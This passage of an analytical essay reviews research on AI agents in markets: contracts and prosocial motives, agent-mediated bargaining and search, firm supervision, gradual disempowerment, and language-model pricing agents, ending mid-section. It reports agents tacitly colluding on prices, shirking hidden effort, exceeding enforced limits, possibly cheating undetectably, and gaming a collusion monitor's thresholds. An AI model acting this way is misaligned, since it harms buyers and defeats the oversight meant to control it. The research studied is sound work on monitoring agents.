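On sound days, the agents face the same dilemma as before. Without a contract, selfish agents never send, which loses 2 on the 80% of days that are sound, or 1.6 on average. A contract that fines an agent 2 whenever it doesn't send makes both send every day. Sending is best on sound days but loses 6 on corrupted ones, so the contract reduces the average loss to 1.2 but doesn't eliminate it.

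Huang and colleagues call this average loss the cooperation gap. For a mechanism M, it is

Δ(M) = average over all states of (highest possible total payoff − total payoff in the best equilibrium under M)

The average weights each state by its probability, and the equilibrium is the best one that selfish agents could reach. This choice favours the rule-maker, since agents may settle on a worse equilibrium. The theorem is that if the environment is "strictly incontractible", Δ(M) is positive for every mechanism M that the contract language allows.

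Prosocial agents could close the gap. In the paper's model, such an agent maximises

V = u + λW

where u is its own payoff, W is the total payoff of all the agents and λ, which is zero or more, measures how much it cares about the total. In the dilemma, if its partner cooperates, the agent scores 2 + 4λ by cooperating and 3 + 3λ by defecting. If its partner defects, it scores 3λ by cooperating and 1 + 2λ by defecting. Both comparisons tip at λ = 1. At exactly 1, cooperating is a best reply but ties with defecting, and above 1 it is strictly better. Because W includes the agent's own payoff, λ = 1 means that it gives its partner's payoff half the weight of its own. That makes sense here, since cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the partner 2.

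In the data example, agents with λ above 1 send data on sound days and withhold it on corrupted ones without a contract, because they act on knowledge that the contract cannot use. Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best outcome is an equilibrium when λ is large enough and the agents know enough to identify that outcome, although worse equilibria may remain.

### How much the theorem assumes

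The theorem follows almost immediately from its premise. Strict incontractibility means that, under every available mechanism, some states have no efficient equilibrium. Even the best equilibrium in those states falls short of efficiency, so the average shortfall must be positive. It is harder to establish how often the premise holds, and a contract that cannot distinguish between two states is not enough to satisfy it.

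The data example shows why. Suppose the contract fines an agent 2 only if it holds its data back while the other agent sends. Then "both send" and "neither sends" are equilibria on every kind of day. Both agents know which kind of day it is, and both gain if they send on sound days and hold back on corrupted ones. If they do so, the gap is zero, although the contract still cannot distinguish the days. They may not manage this, since Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that cooperation is largely a matter of selecting among several equilibria and that a society can get stuck in a bad one. But Δ(M) counts the best equilibrium, so this contract succeeds by the theorem's measure.

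Huang and colleagues describe two situations in which the premise does hold. In one, selfish behaviour leaves the same evidence as good behaviour. If an agent can send an empty file, and the contract records only that a file arrived, any fine for sending an empty file would also apply to a real one, and the gap is 1.6 under every contract. In the other, the temptation to defect exceeds the largest reward or penalty available, as when an operator has too little money to pay a deterrent fine.

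These results don't show how common such situations are. Hidden effort is probably common among AI agents. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) forecasts that economists will study contracts in which an agent's hidden action is its choice of model and amount of computation. A client often can't judge either from a finished report. But evidence can arrive later. An auditor who opened a tenth of the files could see which were empty and whether that day's data were sound. A fine above 10 for an empty file on a sound day would then deter an agent that saves 1 by sending it. The theorem assumes a fixed contract language, but in practice people can often pay for one that distinguishes more cases.

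The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a deeper objection in 1999. If parties can forecast the probabilities of their future payoffs and commit themselves not to renegotiate, then, under one further condition, a mechanism based on payoffs can do as well as a contract that describes every event. Huang and colleagues answer that other economists doubt whether people can reason or commit themselves that well. Software agents may be better at both, so this answer may be weaker for them.

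Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their result fails if contracts can cover everything, or if payments tied to the right outcome can be as large as necessary. So it doesn't contradict the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues, which assumes both full observation and very large payments. In their May 2026 abstract, Huang and colleagues write that "no realistic mechanism" can remove the loss, but the abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, has "no common mechanism". In both versions, the adjective limits which mechanisms the claim covers.

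Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the gaps under all mechanisms are above a single positive number, so a designer can't shrink the gap towards zero by finding ever better mechanisms. Besides the first result, this requires finite numbers of states and actions, and equilibria in which every agent picks a definite action. Then any outcome that isn't the best falls short by at least some positive amount γ, and every state has at least some positive probability p. Each mechanism misses the best outcome in at least one state, so its gap is at least p × γ.

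In the empty-file case that floor is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, far below the actual gap of 1.6. If agents could choose at random, the floor could disappear, because a series of mechanisms might get them to take the best actions 99% of the time, then 99.9%, and so on.

### What the experiments measured

Huang and colleagues tested five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o, Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemma-4-31B. Two copies of a model played one-off dilemmas in which, for example, rival companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud. In the harder version, each player also chose high or low effort, which no contract could detect. The players had no contract, an unenforced written agreement, or an agreement that another model turned into working code. The code could fine players, move payoffs between them or override their choices, except their choice of effort. The prompts told players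 to maximise their own payoff or the group's, or gave them neither goal.

There were 27,000 games in all. The table gives the share of prisoner's dilemmas with hidden effort in which players reached the highest possible total, averaged over the five models.

| | Selfish instruction | No instruction | Prosocial instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Unenforced agreement | 10% | 89% | 100% |
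| Contract enforced by code | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts with hidden effort, Huang and colleagues reported a difference of 60 percentage points between prosocial and selfish players. Without hidden effort, the difference fell to 16 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits their claim that motives matter most for actions that contracts can't cover.

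The prosocial column mainly shows that models follow instructions. A player told to maximise the group's payoff no longer faces a dilemma. That instruction corresponds to an infinitely large λ, so the experiment doesn't show whether a moderate concern for others would be enough.

The results without an instruction are more surprising. Using simpler games without contracts, Huang and colleagues estimated λ at about zero for four of the five models and at least 4.1 for GPT-4o. They conclude that frontier models are not prosocial by default. Yet once players had an agreement that nobody would enforce, the share reaching the best total rose from 9% to 89%. The wording may explain part of this rise, since a published prompt tells the player to honour its commitment. Even so, an estimate from games without agreements poorly predicts how these models behave after making one.

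The score also counts a near miss as a failure. For example, in a game whose payoffs fit the paper's recipe for hidden effort, two cooperators who work hard get 18 each. If one slacks, it gets 20 and the other gets 15, and if both slack, they get 14 each. Without a contract, selfish players both defect and get 6 each. A contract that forces cooperation leaves an equilibrium in which one works and the other slacks, for a total of 35 out of a possible 36. A gap remains, consistent with the theorem, but the contract recovers 23 of the 24 points that selfish players lose without it.

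In the experiment, selfish players with enforced contracts earned 63% of what prosocial players earned without contracts. The selfish players cooperated in only 82% of games, so some of the shortfall came from weak contracts and from both players slacking. Better contracts or coordination could reduce that part of the shortfall.

Agents also drafted contracts badly in a second experiment, which extended GovSim, a simulation of shared resources. Five agents fished from a shared lake for up to twelve months. Over 900 runs, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake alive about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 tons. When fish stocks grew at a known rate, contracts enforced by code reduced the catch by 28 tons, because agents set their limits too low. They renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which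 the contract was provably inefficient. An ideal contract was possible when the growth rate was known, so incontractibility can't explain the failure.

### Good rules or good motives

Huang and colleagues conclude that designers must build agents to be intrinsically prosocial. The opposite view is that rules should work even if every agent is selfish, because nobody can guarantee the motives of other people's agents. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, applies this idea to the modules inside a single AI system. He argues that institutions redirect self-interest rather than suppress it. A property right, for example, leaves people as greedy as before but gives them less to gain from theft than from trade.

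In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) put 18 explicitly selfish agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, into a barter market where traders could take goods without delivering their own. They compared eight conditions, including reputation scores, contracts and sanctions, while adding up to 16 hostile agents. Mediation, in which traders can let neutral software carry out the exchange, held up best. The strongest attack cut honest agents' payoffs by 13.3%, but the market survived. The result supports using rules to govern selfish agents where delivery is easy to verify, but because the software could detect whether goods had changed hands, it is weak evidence about cases where effort is hidden.

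Owners choosing between selfish and prosocial agents face the same dilemma as the agents themselves. Suppose two owners each choose either a selfish agent or a prosocial one with λ above 1, which always cooperates in the small dilemma. If both choose prosocial agents, each owner gets 2. If one switches to a selfish agent, that owner gets 3 and the other gets 0. Huang and colleagues prove that in strict dilemmas everyone is better off when all agents cooperate than when all defect, but this gives no owner a reason to be the first to choose a prosocial agent. If agents meet at random and a share q of them are prosocial, a prosocial agent earns 2q on average and a selfish one earns 1 + 2q, so the selfish agent always earns 1 more.

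Huang and colleagues accept that a single defector can cause a collapse, and suggest that agents inspect one another's code before dealing. If prosocial agents could recognise each other and refuse all other partners, they would earn 2 each, while selfish agents dealing among themselves would earn 1. But an operator could show one prompt and run another. Certifying motives therefore requires verification and penalties, which mechanism design already depends on.

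Someone also has to decide whose payoffs count in W. If W covers only the two sellers in the pricing example, prosocial agents will set the price at 8, as the sellers' contract did. If it includes the buyers, the total is highest at a price of 2, but the sellers earn nothing at that price, so few would choose an agent that aimed for it. Writing W into an agent is another incomplete contract, which can have any of the gaps that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe. Huang and colleagues also cite a proof that altruism can make traffic-like congestion games less efficient, though these games are not social dilemmas as they define them.

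The best argument for giving agents good motives is that selfish agents look for whatever a rule leaves out. In the fishing experiment, they tried to exceed the enforced limit in 28% of rounds. In the one-off games, they cooperated as required but made less effort where no one could see. Closing every gap with audits and fines may cost more than it saves, and strict rules on the visible part of a job may draw effort away from the rest.

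The right balance between rules and motives probably depends on who controls the agents. A company that runs all the agents on a shared project can set and check their goals, so it can rely more on motives where effort is hard to observe. The operator of a marketplace open to strangers has to assume that some agents are selfish and design rules around actions it can verify. The marketplace would still gain from prosocial agents in situations the rules don't cover, as long as those agents stop cooperating with partners that exploit them.

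## What economic models predict for markets and firms that use agents

Transaction costs are the expenses of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. If these costs exceed the gains from a contract, it is not worth signing. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that much of this expense is human labour, and that AI agents could do the same work very cheaply.

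Ronald Coase built two arguments on transaction costs. In 1937 he argued that firms exist because organising work internally can cost less than buying it on the market. He also argued that when transaction costs are low, people can settle harms by a private deal, as a polluter and a neighbour might.

### A building and a hundred neighbours

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier applies the bargaining argument to a developer who wants to build an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. In his scheme, the developer's agent has to find the price at which every homeowner would agree. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

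Suppose the developer would gain 450,000 from the building and each of 100 homeowners can veto it. Sixty of them would accept it for 2,000 each. The other forty would lose their afternoon sun and want 5,000 each. Compensation comes to 320,000, which leaves 130,000 to share. If lawyers charge 2,000 to negotiate and sign with each owner, their fees total 200,000 and the deal isn't worth pursuing. If agents do the same work for 20 per owner, their fees total 2,000 and the parties gain 128,000 between them.

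If the developer instead had the right to build, the owners would have to pay him at least 450,000 to stop. That is more than the building would cost them, so he would build and they would bear the loss. The building goes up in both cases, but the owners are 320,000 worse off when he has the right. Krier accepts that agents cannot settle who should start with the right, and calls this a constitutional choice. He also concedes that poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the money, so a low asking price doesn't prove that the harm is small.

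### How cheap bargaining can still fail

The developer doesn't know the least each owner would accept, and each owner has a reason to overstate it. If all 100 ask for 1,300 more than their true minimum, the extra 130,000 exceeds the gain and the deal fails. It would also fail if two owners each held out for an extra 70,000.

Krier suggests that owners form a bargaining club in which each privately enters a minimum price. Software would use these minimums to make one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays every owner the same price. He argues that overstating a minimum would then risk the deal without raising anyone's payment. This is wrong for at least one owner. If everyone must consent, the common price has to meet the highest minimum, so the owner who set it can raise the price by asking for more. In the example, the deal fails even if everyone is honest, because paying 100 owners 5,000 each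 would take 500,000.

He would also tax owners on the price they claim. At 5% a year, an owner who claims 75,000 instead of 5,000 would pay an extra 3,500. The tax would discourage bluffing, but an owner who really values the view at 75,000 would pay as much as one who is bluffing. Krier says such institutions can be voluntary, but an owner who plans to hold out would be unlikely to join this one.

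Agents could make bargaining harder. Hadfield and Koh note that people often do better by delegating to a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. An owner can choose an AI agent's goals much more freely than a human negotiator's temperament. If everyone picks a stubborn agent, they may lose the gain they were bargaining over. Agents can also negotiate for longer. Classic bargaining models assume that people settle because their time is scarce, but Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to run many negotiations at once and to start them months earlier.

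Low costs also cause congestion. Suppose a job is worth 1,000 more to an applicant than her alternatives, and each application takes effort she values at 30. She applies only where her chance is above 3%. If an agent can apply for her at a cost of 0.10, she gains by applying wherever her chance is above 1 in 10,000. Every applicant can do the same, and the employer has to read all the applications. A careful letter also no longer shows the employer that the applicant particularly wanted the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring some costs back, for example by charging for each post. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge automated visitors for each page they collect.

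Some of the predicted gains are more likely than others. Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to choose better. Agents could also make it practical to use matching methods that require each person to rank thousands of jobs or homes. But price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet arrived, although economists had expected it to eliminate them. When products differ, easier search can raise prices, and sellers may make their prices harder to compare as buyers' agents improve.

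An agent's mistakes can also affect other buyers. Hadfield and Koh reason that prices stay accurate in a large market if errors in individual purchases are independent and average out to zero. But if millions of buyers use agents that favour the same marketplace, prices no longer reflect what people want.

### Search that depends on earlier buyers

*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models markets in which each buyer learns from earlier ones. In its example, a customer needs a caterer, and a firm is suitable only if it passes a series of tests, which might cover cuisine, the date and a guest's dietary restriction. The customer can pay to check some of these before buying and discovers the rest afterwards. A platform passes the results on to later customers.

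When a single check covers everything the customer can inspect, she scores each firm by

score = V × Q − P − c ÷ π

V is what a successful purchase is worth to her, P is the price and c is the cost of a check. She uses earlier customers' results to estimate π, the probability that the firm passes the check, and Q, the probability that it turns out well if it passes. She checks the firms with positive scores, starting with the highest, and buys from the first that passes. Lucier and colleagues prove that no other way of searching does better on average, given her beliefs.

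Early bad luck can permanently exclude a good firm from the market. Suppose V is 100 for the keenest customer, Q is 0.9 and P is 40. The score is then 50 − c ÷ π. If a check costs 10, nobody will inspect the firm once the estimate of π falls to 0.2, and without inspections the estimate can't recover. If a check costs 2, customers keep inspecting until the estimate falls to 0.04. Lucier and colleagues prove that, with fixed prices and the same tests open to inspection, cheaper checks can only reduce the chance of losing a firm, and that buyers do at least as well in the long run.

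Lucier and colleagues prove that more informative checks can leave buyers worse off when the platform records only that a seller failed, and not which test it failed. Suppose a good caterer suits 80% of customers on cuisine and date, and a poor one suits 40%. For either caterer, half of those customers have a guest whose diet it can't accommodate. If customers check only cuisine and date, a good caterer fails 20% of checks and a poor one 60%. If agents also ask about diet, the figures rise to 60% and 80%. Each failure is then weaker evidence that the caterer is poor, but a good caterer fails three times as often, so later customers may stop considering it. More informative checks leave buyers at least as well off if the platform records the result of each test, one payment covers the whole inspection, and prices stay fixed.

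In simulations, 5,000 customers searched among 15 firms. When customers could inspect everything before buying, an average of 13.3 firms survived if the platform recorded each test, and 6.7 if it recorded only the overall result. Buyers in the main simulation gained from more informative checks even when the platform recorded only the overall result, so such checks can harm buyers but usually did not do so there.

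Stricter checks can also raise prices. If ten caterers serve a town and a stricter check leaves four suitable for a customer instead of eight, each of the four faces less competition and can charge more. Lucier and colleagues show that this can reduce consumer surplus even when the platform records every test and the market loses no firms. They also prove that, when prices are flexible, cheaper search helps buyers only if all the firms that remain in the market are equally good and equally likely to suit a customer. Shahidi and colleagues' warning concerns products that differ, so it falls outside this case.

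The model also assumes that feedback is truthful and that agents are loyal to the people they serve. It would no longer apply if a caterer posted false reviews or an agent took payments from caterers.

### Who supplies the agent and who pays for it

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which users choose and take from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies to its visitors. A user-chosen agent can compare platforms and keep its user's data from them. But it may cost more to run and lack the platform's own data, and a platform can slow it down or block it. A platform's agent is convenient and well integrated, but it may steer users towards what the platform prefers to sell, and they can't take it elsewhere.

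What an agent's provider earns matters as much as who chose the agent. Suppose a shopper can buy headphones A, which are worth 100 to her and cost 70, or headphones B, which are worth 90 to her and cost 75. She gains 30 from A and 15 from B. The table shows what the provider earns.

| Source of revenue | If she buys A | If she buys B |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription of 5 a month | 5 | 5 |
| Commission of 4% | 2.80 | 3.00 |
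| B's maker pays 6 for each sale | 0 | 6 |
| Platform owns brand B and earns 20 on it | 2.80 | 20 |

Only the subscription gives the provider no reason to recommend B. But an agent may do better with more computation, which the provider pays for, so a flat fee rewards the provider for using as little as subscribers will tolerate. Shahidi and colleagues think that once extra computation brings only small improvements, providers may offer agents free with advertising, or bundle them with phones or deliveries. A user could then choose her own agent and still get one that works for advertisers.

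Krier expects competition to prevent this, because users will leave an agent that serves them badly. But the shopper who buys B still gains 15 and may never learn about A. Switching may also be harder than he expects if an agent has spent years learning a user's tastes and the user can't transfer that knowledge to a new agent. Krier proposes vouchers for people who can't afford a good agent, but experiments are needed to measure how much users lose by having a weaker one.

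Sellers' agents raise a similar problem. Hadfield and Koh point out that a company selling agents to competing firms could attract customers by offering agents that are good at keeping prices high, and the firms wouldn't have to deal with one another.

### The size of firms and who supervises

If transaction costs explain why firms exist, cheaper transactions should make firms smaller. But agents could also make it cheaper to coordinate work inside a firm. Suppose a company can do its own payroll for 100 plus 20 for supervision, or buy the service for 90 plus 40 to find and monitor a supplier. It does the work itself, because 120 is less than 130. If agents reduce the cost of finding and monitoring a supplier to 4 and the cost of supervision to 10, the company buys the service for 94 instead of doing the work itself for 110. But if agents reduce supervision to 2 and the internal work to 85,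 the company keeps payroll in-house, for 87 instead of 94.

Hadfield and Koh mostly expect agents to make firms larger. In 1933 the economist Frank Knight asked what stops a firm from growing indefinitely, and many of the answers since then concern human limits. People communicate slowly, and most would rather not work. Agents can share information almost instantly, and designers may be able to train them not to shirk. Their work also generates data that can improve every copy in the firm, so a large firm's costs may keep falling. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which, as organisational costs fall, an economy of many specialised firms suddenly becomes one with a few giants operating across industries. This result is theoretical, and nobody knows how soon a real economy would reach that point.

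One proposed rule for delegation is that the last person or agent to check a decision should be the one with the highest ratio between the chance of correcting a wrong decision and the chance of spoiling a right one. Suppose a person corrects 60% of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of right ones, a ratio of 12, while an agent corrects 80% and spoils 10%, a ratio of 8. If 20% of decisions start out wrong, 9.2% are wrong at the end when the person goes last and 11.2% when the agent does. If the agent spoiled only 4%, its ratio would be 20 and it should go last. The rule applies where the right answer is known, which excludes many decisions about what a firm ought to do.

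Supervision may also pass to agents because people can't follow what other agents are doing. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might cheat in ways humans can't detect, and that copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. If 100 clerks each make one decision a day and independently get 1% wrong, the firm has about one error a day to correct. A hundred copies of one agent with the same error rate might make no errors for 99 days and then 100 on the next.

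### When institutions need people less

A firm that needs fewer workers has less reason to care what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's labour and consent. As AI systems replace people, this dependence weakens, and institutions could gradually stop serving human interests without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how they expect it to happen: people lose jobs and economic influence, AI-generated content reshapes culture, and an effective state run by AI leaves citizens without democratic participation.

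If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike by half the workforce costs it 40% of its revenue. If it gets 10% from wages and the rest from companies run by agents, the same strike costs it 5%. Its officials can then ignore the strikers more easily, but not the companies. Firms find it hard to resist automation because one that keeps its staff while its rivals automate may go out of business.

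*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that competition matters and that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, a limit that would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. But it argues that these paths still depend on misaligned AI and are much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power. The dispute is partly about what "misaligned" means. The two pricing agents were aligned in the sense that they did what their owners wanted, but they still harmed buyers. If an aligned agent must also protect humanity's wider interests, disempowerment would count as misalignment by definition.

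Another objection is that people don't need to work to keep their influence. A democratic state could tax or own the companies and share the proceeds, and citizens would still have their votes. But future leaders would have to honour the arrangement. Krier, drawing on the economist Daron Acemoglu, acknowledges that people who hold political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody outside the state can enforce the promise. He hopes that public records of agents' deals and automated audits would help deter abuse.

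Krier also thinks agents would give ordinary people more power, because the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's pollution. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that agents loyal to different individuals may struggle to coordinate, so companies and states could gain influence faster than individuals do. It concludes that people need both loyal agents and a state committed to empowering its citizens. The developer example supports this conclusion. The homeowners received 320,000 because the law gave them a veto, and without it better agents would have won them nothing.

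Jedlička objects that the argument treats technology as the driver of history. In his view, it includes feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, and it describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People may organise against AI, and governments may respond. This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, though resistance takes power, and workers have more of it while firms still need them. Jedlička also expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

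## Simulated price competition and attempts to stop collusion

The two-seller arithmetic shows that a high price can last once sellers have reached it, but not that learning programs would reach it on their own. To test whether they would, researchers let programs set prices or quantities for hundreds to millions of rounds. They compare the outcome with the competitive price, the price in the Nash equilibrium of a single round. This price is somewhat above cost if the sellers' products differ.

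### Punishment and return

In the earlier example, the threat of pricing at cost for ever held the price at 6, but a much shorter punishment can be enough. Suppose each seller values profit in each round at 90% of profit in the round before, and both respond to an undercut by pricing at cost temporarily, then returning to 6. The undercutter gains 156 at once. If the punishment lasts one round, it loses its usual profit of 160, which it values at 160 × 0.9 = 144, so undercutting still pays. If the punishment lasts two rounds, the loss rises to about 274 and undercutting no longer pays. This works only if the sellers meet repeatedly, can see each other's prices and manage to return to the high price after the punishment.

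A Q-learning program can pick up this pattern by trial and error. It keeps a table with an entry for every price it could charge after every pair of prices in the previous round. Each entry estimates the profit that will follow, now and later. After each round, the program updates the entry it used:

new entry = (1 − a) × old entry + a × (profit this round + d × best entry for the new pair of prices)

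Here a is the speed of learning and d is the weight on the future. If the program undercuts from 6 and then earns little for several rounds, its entry for undercutting falls. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had such programs compete in a simulated market, where they kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. The researchers interpreted the programs' behaviour as reward and punishment.

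### The objection about poor exploration

Abada and Lambin (2023) suggested that some seemingly collusive prices may come from programs that haven't explored enough. Suppose two programs charge 6, and one tries 5.90 only once, when its rival happens to be testing a price of 4. It sells nothing, records 5.90 as a bad price and returns to 6. If the same happens to its rival, both stay at 6 although neither would punish an undercutter. Buyers pay as much as they would under collusion, but a seller that searched more thoroughly would soon end this kind of high price. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by forcing one program to undercut and seeing whether the other retaliates.

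There is good evidence that learning does not usually lead to high prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran seven standard learning programs in every possible pairing for ten million rounds. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller made every sale. Of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. Five of the seven pairings with UCB did too, but two UCB programs playing each other stayed close to the highest price allowed. Pairs that couldn't use their rival's price typically took about 600,000 rounds to settle, so a high price after a few thousand rounds may only mean that the programs are still learning. These results show that prices depend heavily on the program and the market. They don't overturn the result of Calvano and colleagues, who used Q-learning and products that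 differed.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without any training in the market. In work first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave each of two competing firms a copy of GPT-4 to set its price for 300 rounds. Each copy saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The copies didn't know the demand curve and couldn't send messages.

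Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts tested. A prompt that told the model to avoid actions that "undermine profitability" brought profits close to those of a monopoly. The other prompt, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, led to lower prices. To test whether fear of retaliation mattered, the researchers rewound finished runs, replaced a model's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and restarted from there. The model then charged more, which suggests that such reasoning helped cause the high prices.

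*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% went above the monopoly price. Under the second prompt, 29% of runs ended above the competitive price.

Real sellers also differ more from each other than two copies of one model do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one feature of the sellers at a time, using small open models derived from DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" model was one prompted to value future profits highly.

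| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one told to maximise only current profit | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

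These results mostly fit the theory of punishment. In a typical run with unequal information, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60 and ignored the rival's attempts to lead the price up. The rival then settled at 1.55 to take some of that seller's customers. Differences in model size didn't help buyers, because the larger model held a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it. Adding a third seller didn't help either, so a regulator couldn't rely on one new competitor to bring prices down.

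How a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as the choice of model. Bichler and colleagues found that when products were identical, buyers received only 15% of the gains from trade if models set a price every round from a full record of both sellers' prices. Buyers received 95% when other models were given summaries of their own results and revised a range of prices every 25 or 50 rounds. When products differed, hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the price increase.

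Hiding prices does not reliably prevent collusion. In one run, a seller that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices remained profitable, because the rival kept returning to a high price. The seller without price information earned 71% of the profit, and buyers still paid well above the competitive price.

### Three regimes for the same two firms

Firms can also compete by choosing how much to produce, with the price depending on total output (Cournot competition). Lin and colleagues (2024) had language models run two firms, each of which could make up to 100 units a round, split between goods A and B. In one version, the first firm made A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the second had the opposite costs. The models quickly divided the market, and each firm often made about 80 units of its cheaper good and 5 of the other.

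In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used this market to compare three regimes. In the first, the models were told only to maximise long-run profit. In the second, the prompt also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. In the third, software monitored the firms and enforced sanctions set out in a public "governance graph". The reasoning comes from a companion paper with the same main title, in which Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should change which behaviour the agents' environment rewards, since checks on individual agents can miss collusion.

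The governance graph has five states: active, warned, fined, suspended and credited. Arrows between the states show every move the institution may make. Before the first round, the institution publishes a file that lists the states, the arrows, the fine rates and the conditions for each move. The enforcement software can make only the moves in this file.

Every firm starts as active. Each round, a detector looks at the firms' outputs and market shares for four signs:

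- both firms change their output in the same direction at once
- their outputs stay very similar for several rounds
- one firm dominates a good
- a firm concentrates on one good

The detector applies fixed thresholds and uses no language model. When a firm crosses a threshold, the detector opens a case with the evidence attached. A second program, the controller, checks that the published rules allow a move and then carries it out.

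The controller first issues a warning without a fine. If the evidence persists, the controller takes 35% of the firm's profit for the round, then 75%, then all of it, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort, it suspends the firm, which then produces nothing for, say, five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can earn a credit after two rounds of improvement and use it to lower its fine by one level, or return directly to active status if its record is clean. It gets no relief while one firm still dominates the market for a good. The controller records each case and move in an append-only log, along with a digital fingerprint of the rules in force. Before the next decision, each firm receives a notice stating its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

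As in the earlier pricing example, the expected fine has to exceed the gain from colluding. With the costs and demand that Lin and colleagues used, each firm would earn about 1,444 a round by competing and 1,800 by dividing the market perfectly, a gain of 356. A 35% fine on 1,800 is 630, which deters a firm that expects more than about a 56% chance of paying it, while at the top rate a 20% chance is enough.

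### What the experiment found

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others. They ran each of these six configurations 15 times per regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. Every run received a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
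|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs at tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs at tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean from 3.2 to 2.4 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.9 to 3.6 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

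The change in behaviour is large, but the comparison somewhat favours the graph. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tuned the graph's rules in pilot runs, while the prohibition was a single fixed text. The graph's notices also gave each firm feedback on its performance every round and advice to diversify. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much of the effect came from the fines.

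### What a collusion tier measures

The tier depends on concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a good, which ranges from 0.5 when two firms split the market equally to 1 when one firm has all of it. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two goods. The researchers compare both measures with their levels in the competitive equilibrium. A run is at tier 4 if, for example, specialisation is more than 150% above its competitive level or concentration is more than 80% above its competitive level.

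Neither quantity is a price. The table applies the scoring rule to four possible outcomes, again using the costs and demand from Lin and colleagues.

| | Competition | Division with low output | Division with high output | Equal split with low output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer good | 47 and 27 | 60 and 0 | 80 and 5 | 30 and 30 |
| Price of each good | 63.30 | 70 | 57.50 | 70 |
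| Firms' joint profit | 2,889 | 3,600 | 2,875 | 3,000 |
| Consumer surplus | 2,689 | 1,800 | 3,613 | 1,800 |
| Collusion tier | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues often saw the third outcome, which counts as severe collusion even though buyers pay less than they would under competition. In the last outcome, both firms restrict output and charge the monopoly price, but the score shows no evidence of collusion. The detector might still flag them because their outputs stay so similar, but it would probably also flag two competing firms with equal costs.

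The reported profits raise the same doubt. Without governance, the firms' total profit of 79,829 equals only 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more (the original game lasted 50), the ungoverned firms earned less on average than competing firms would have. Many of them may have divided the market but produced too much to benefit from it. Profits were lower under the graph, but partly because of fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no prices or consumer surplus, so the experiment shows that enforced rules reduced market division but not that buyers gained.

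The detector and the score also use the same two measures. An institution that fines specialisation will probably reduce specialisation, whatever happens to prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

### False alarms and open markets

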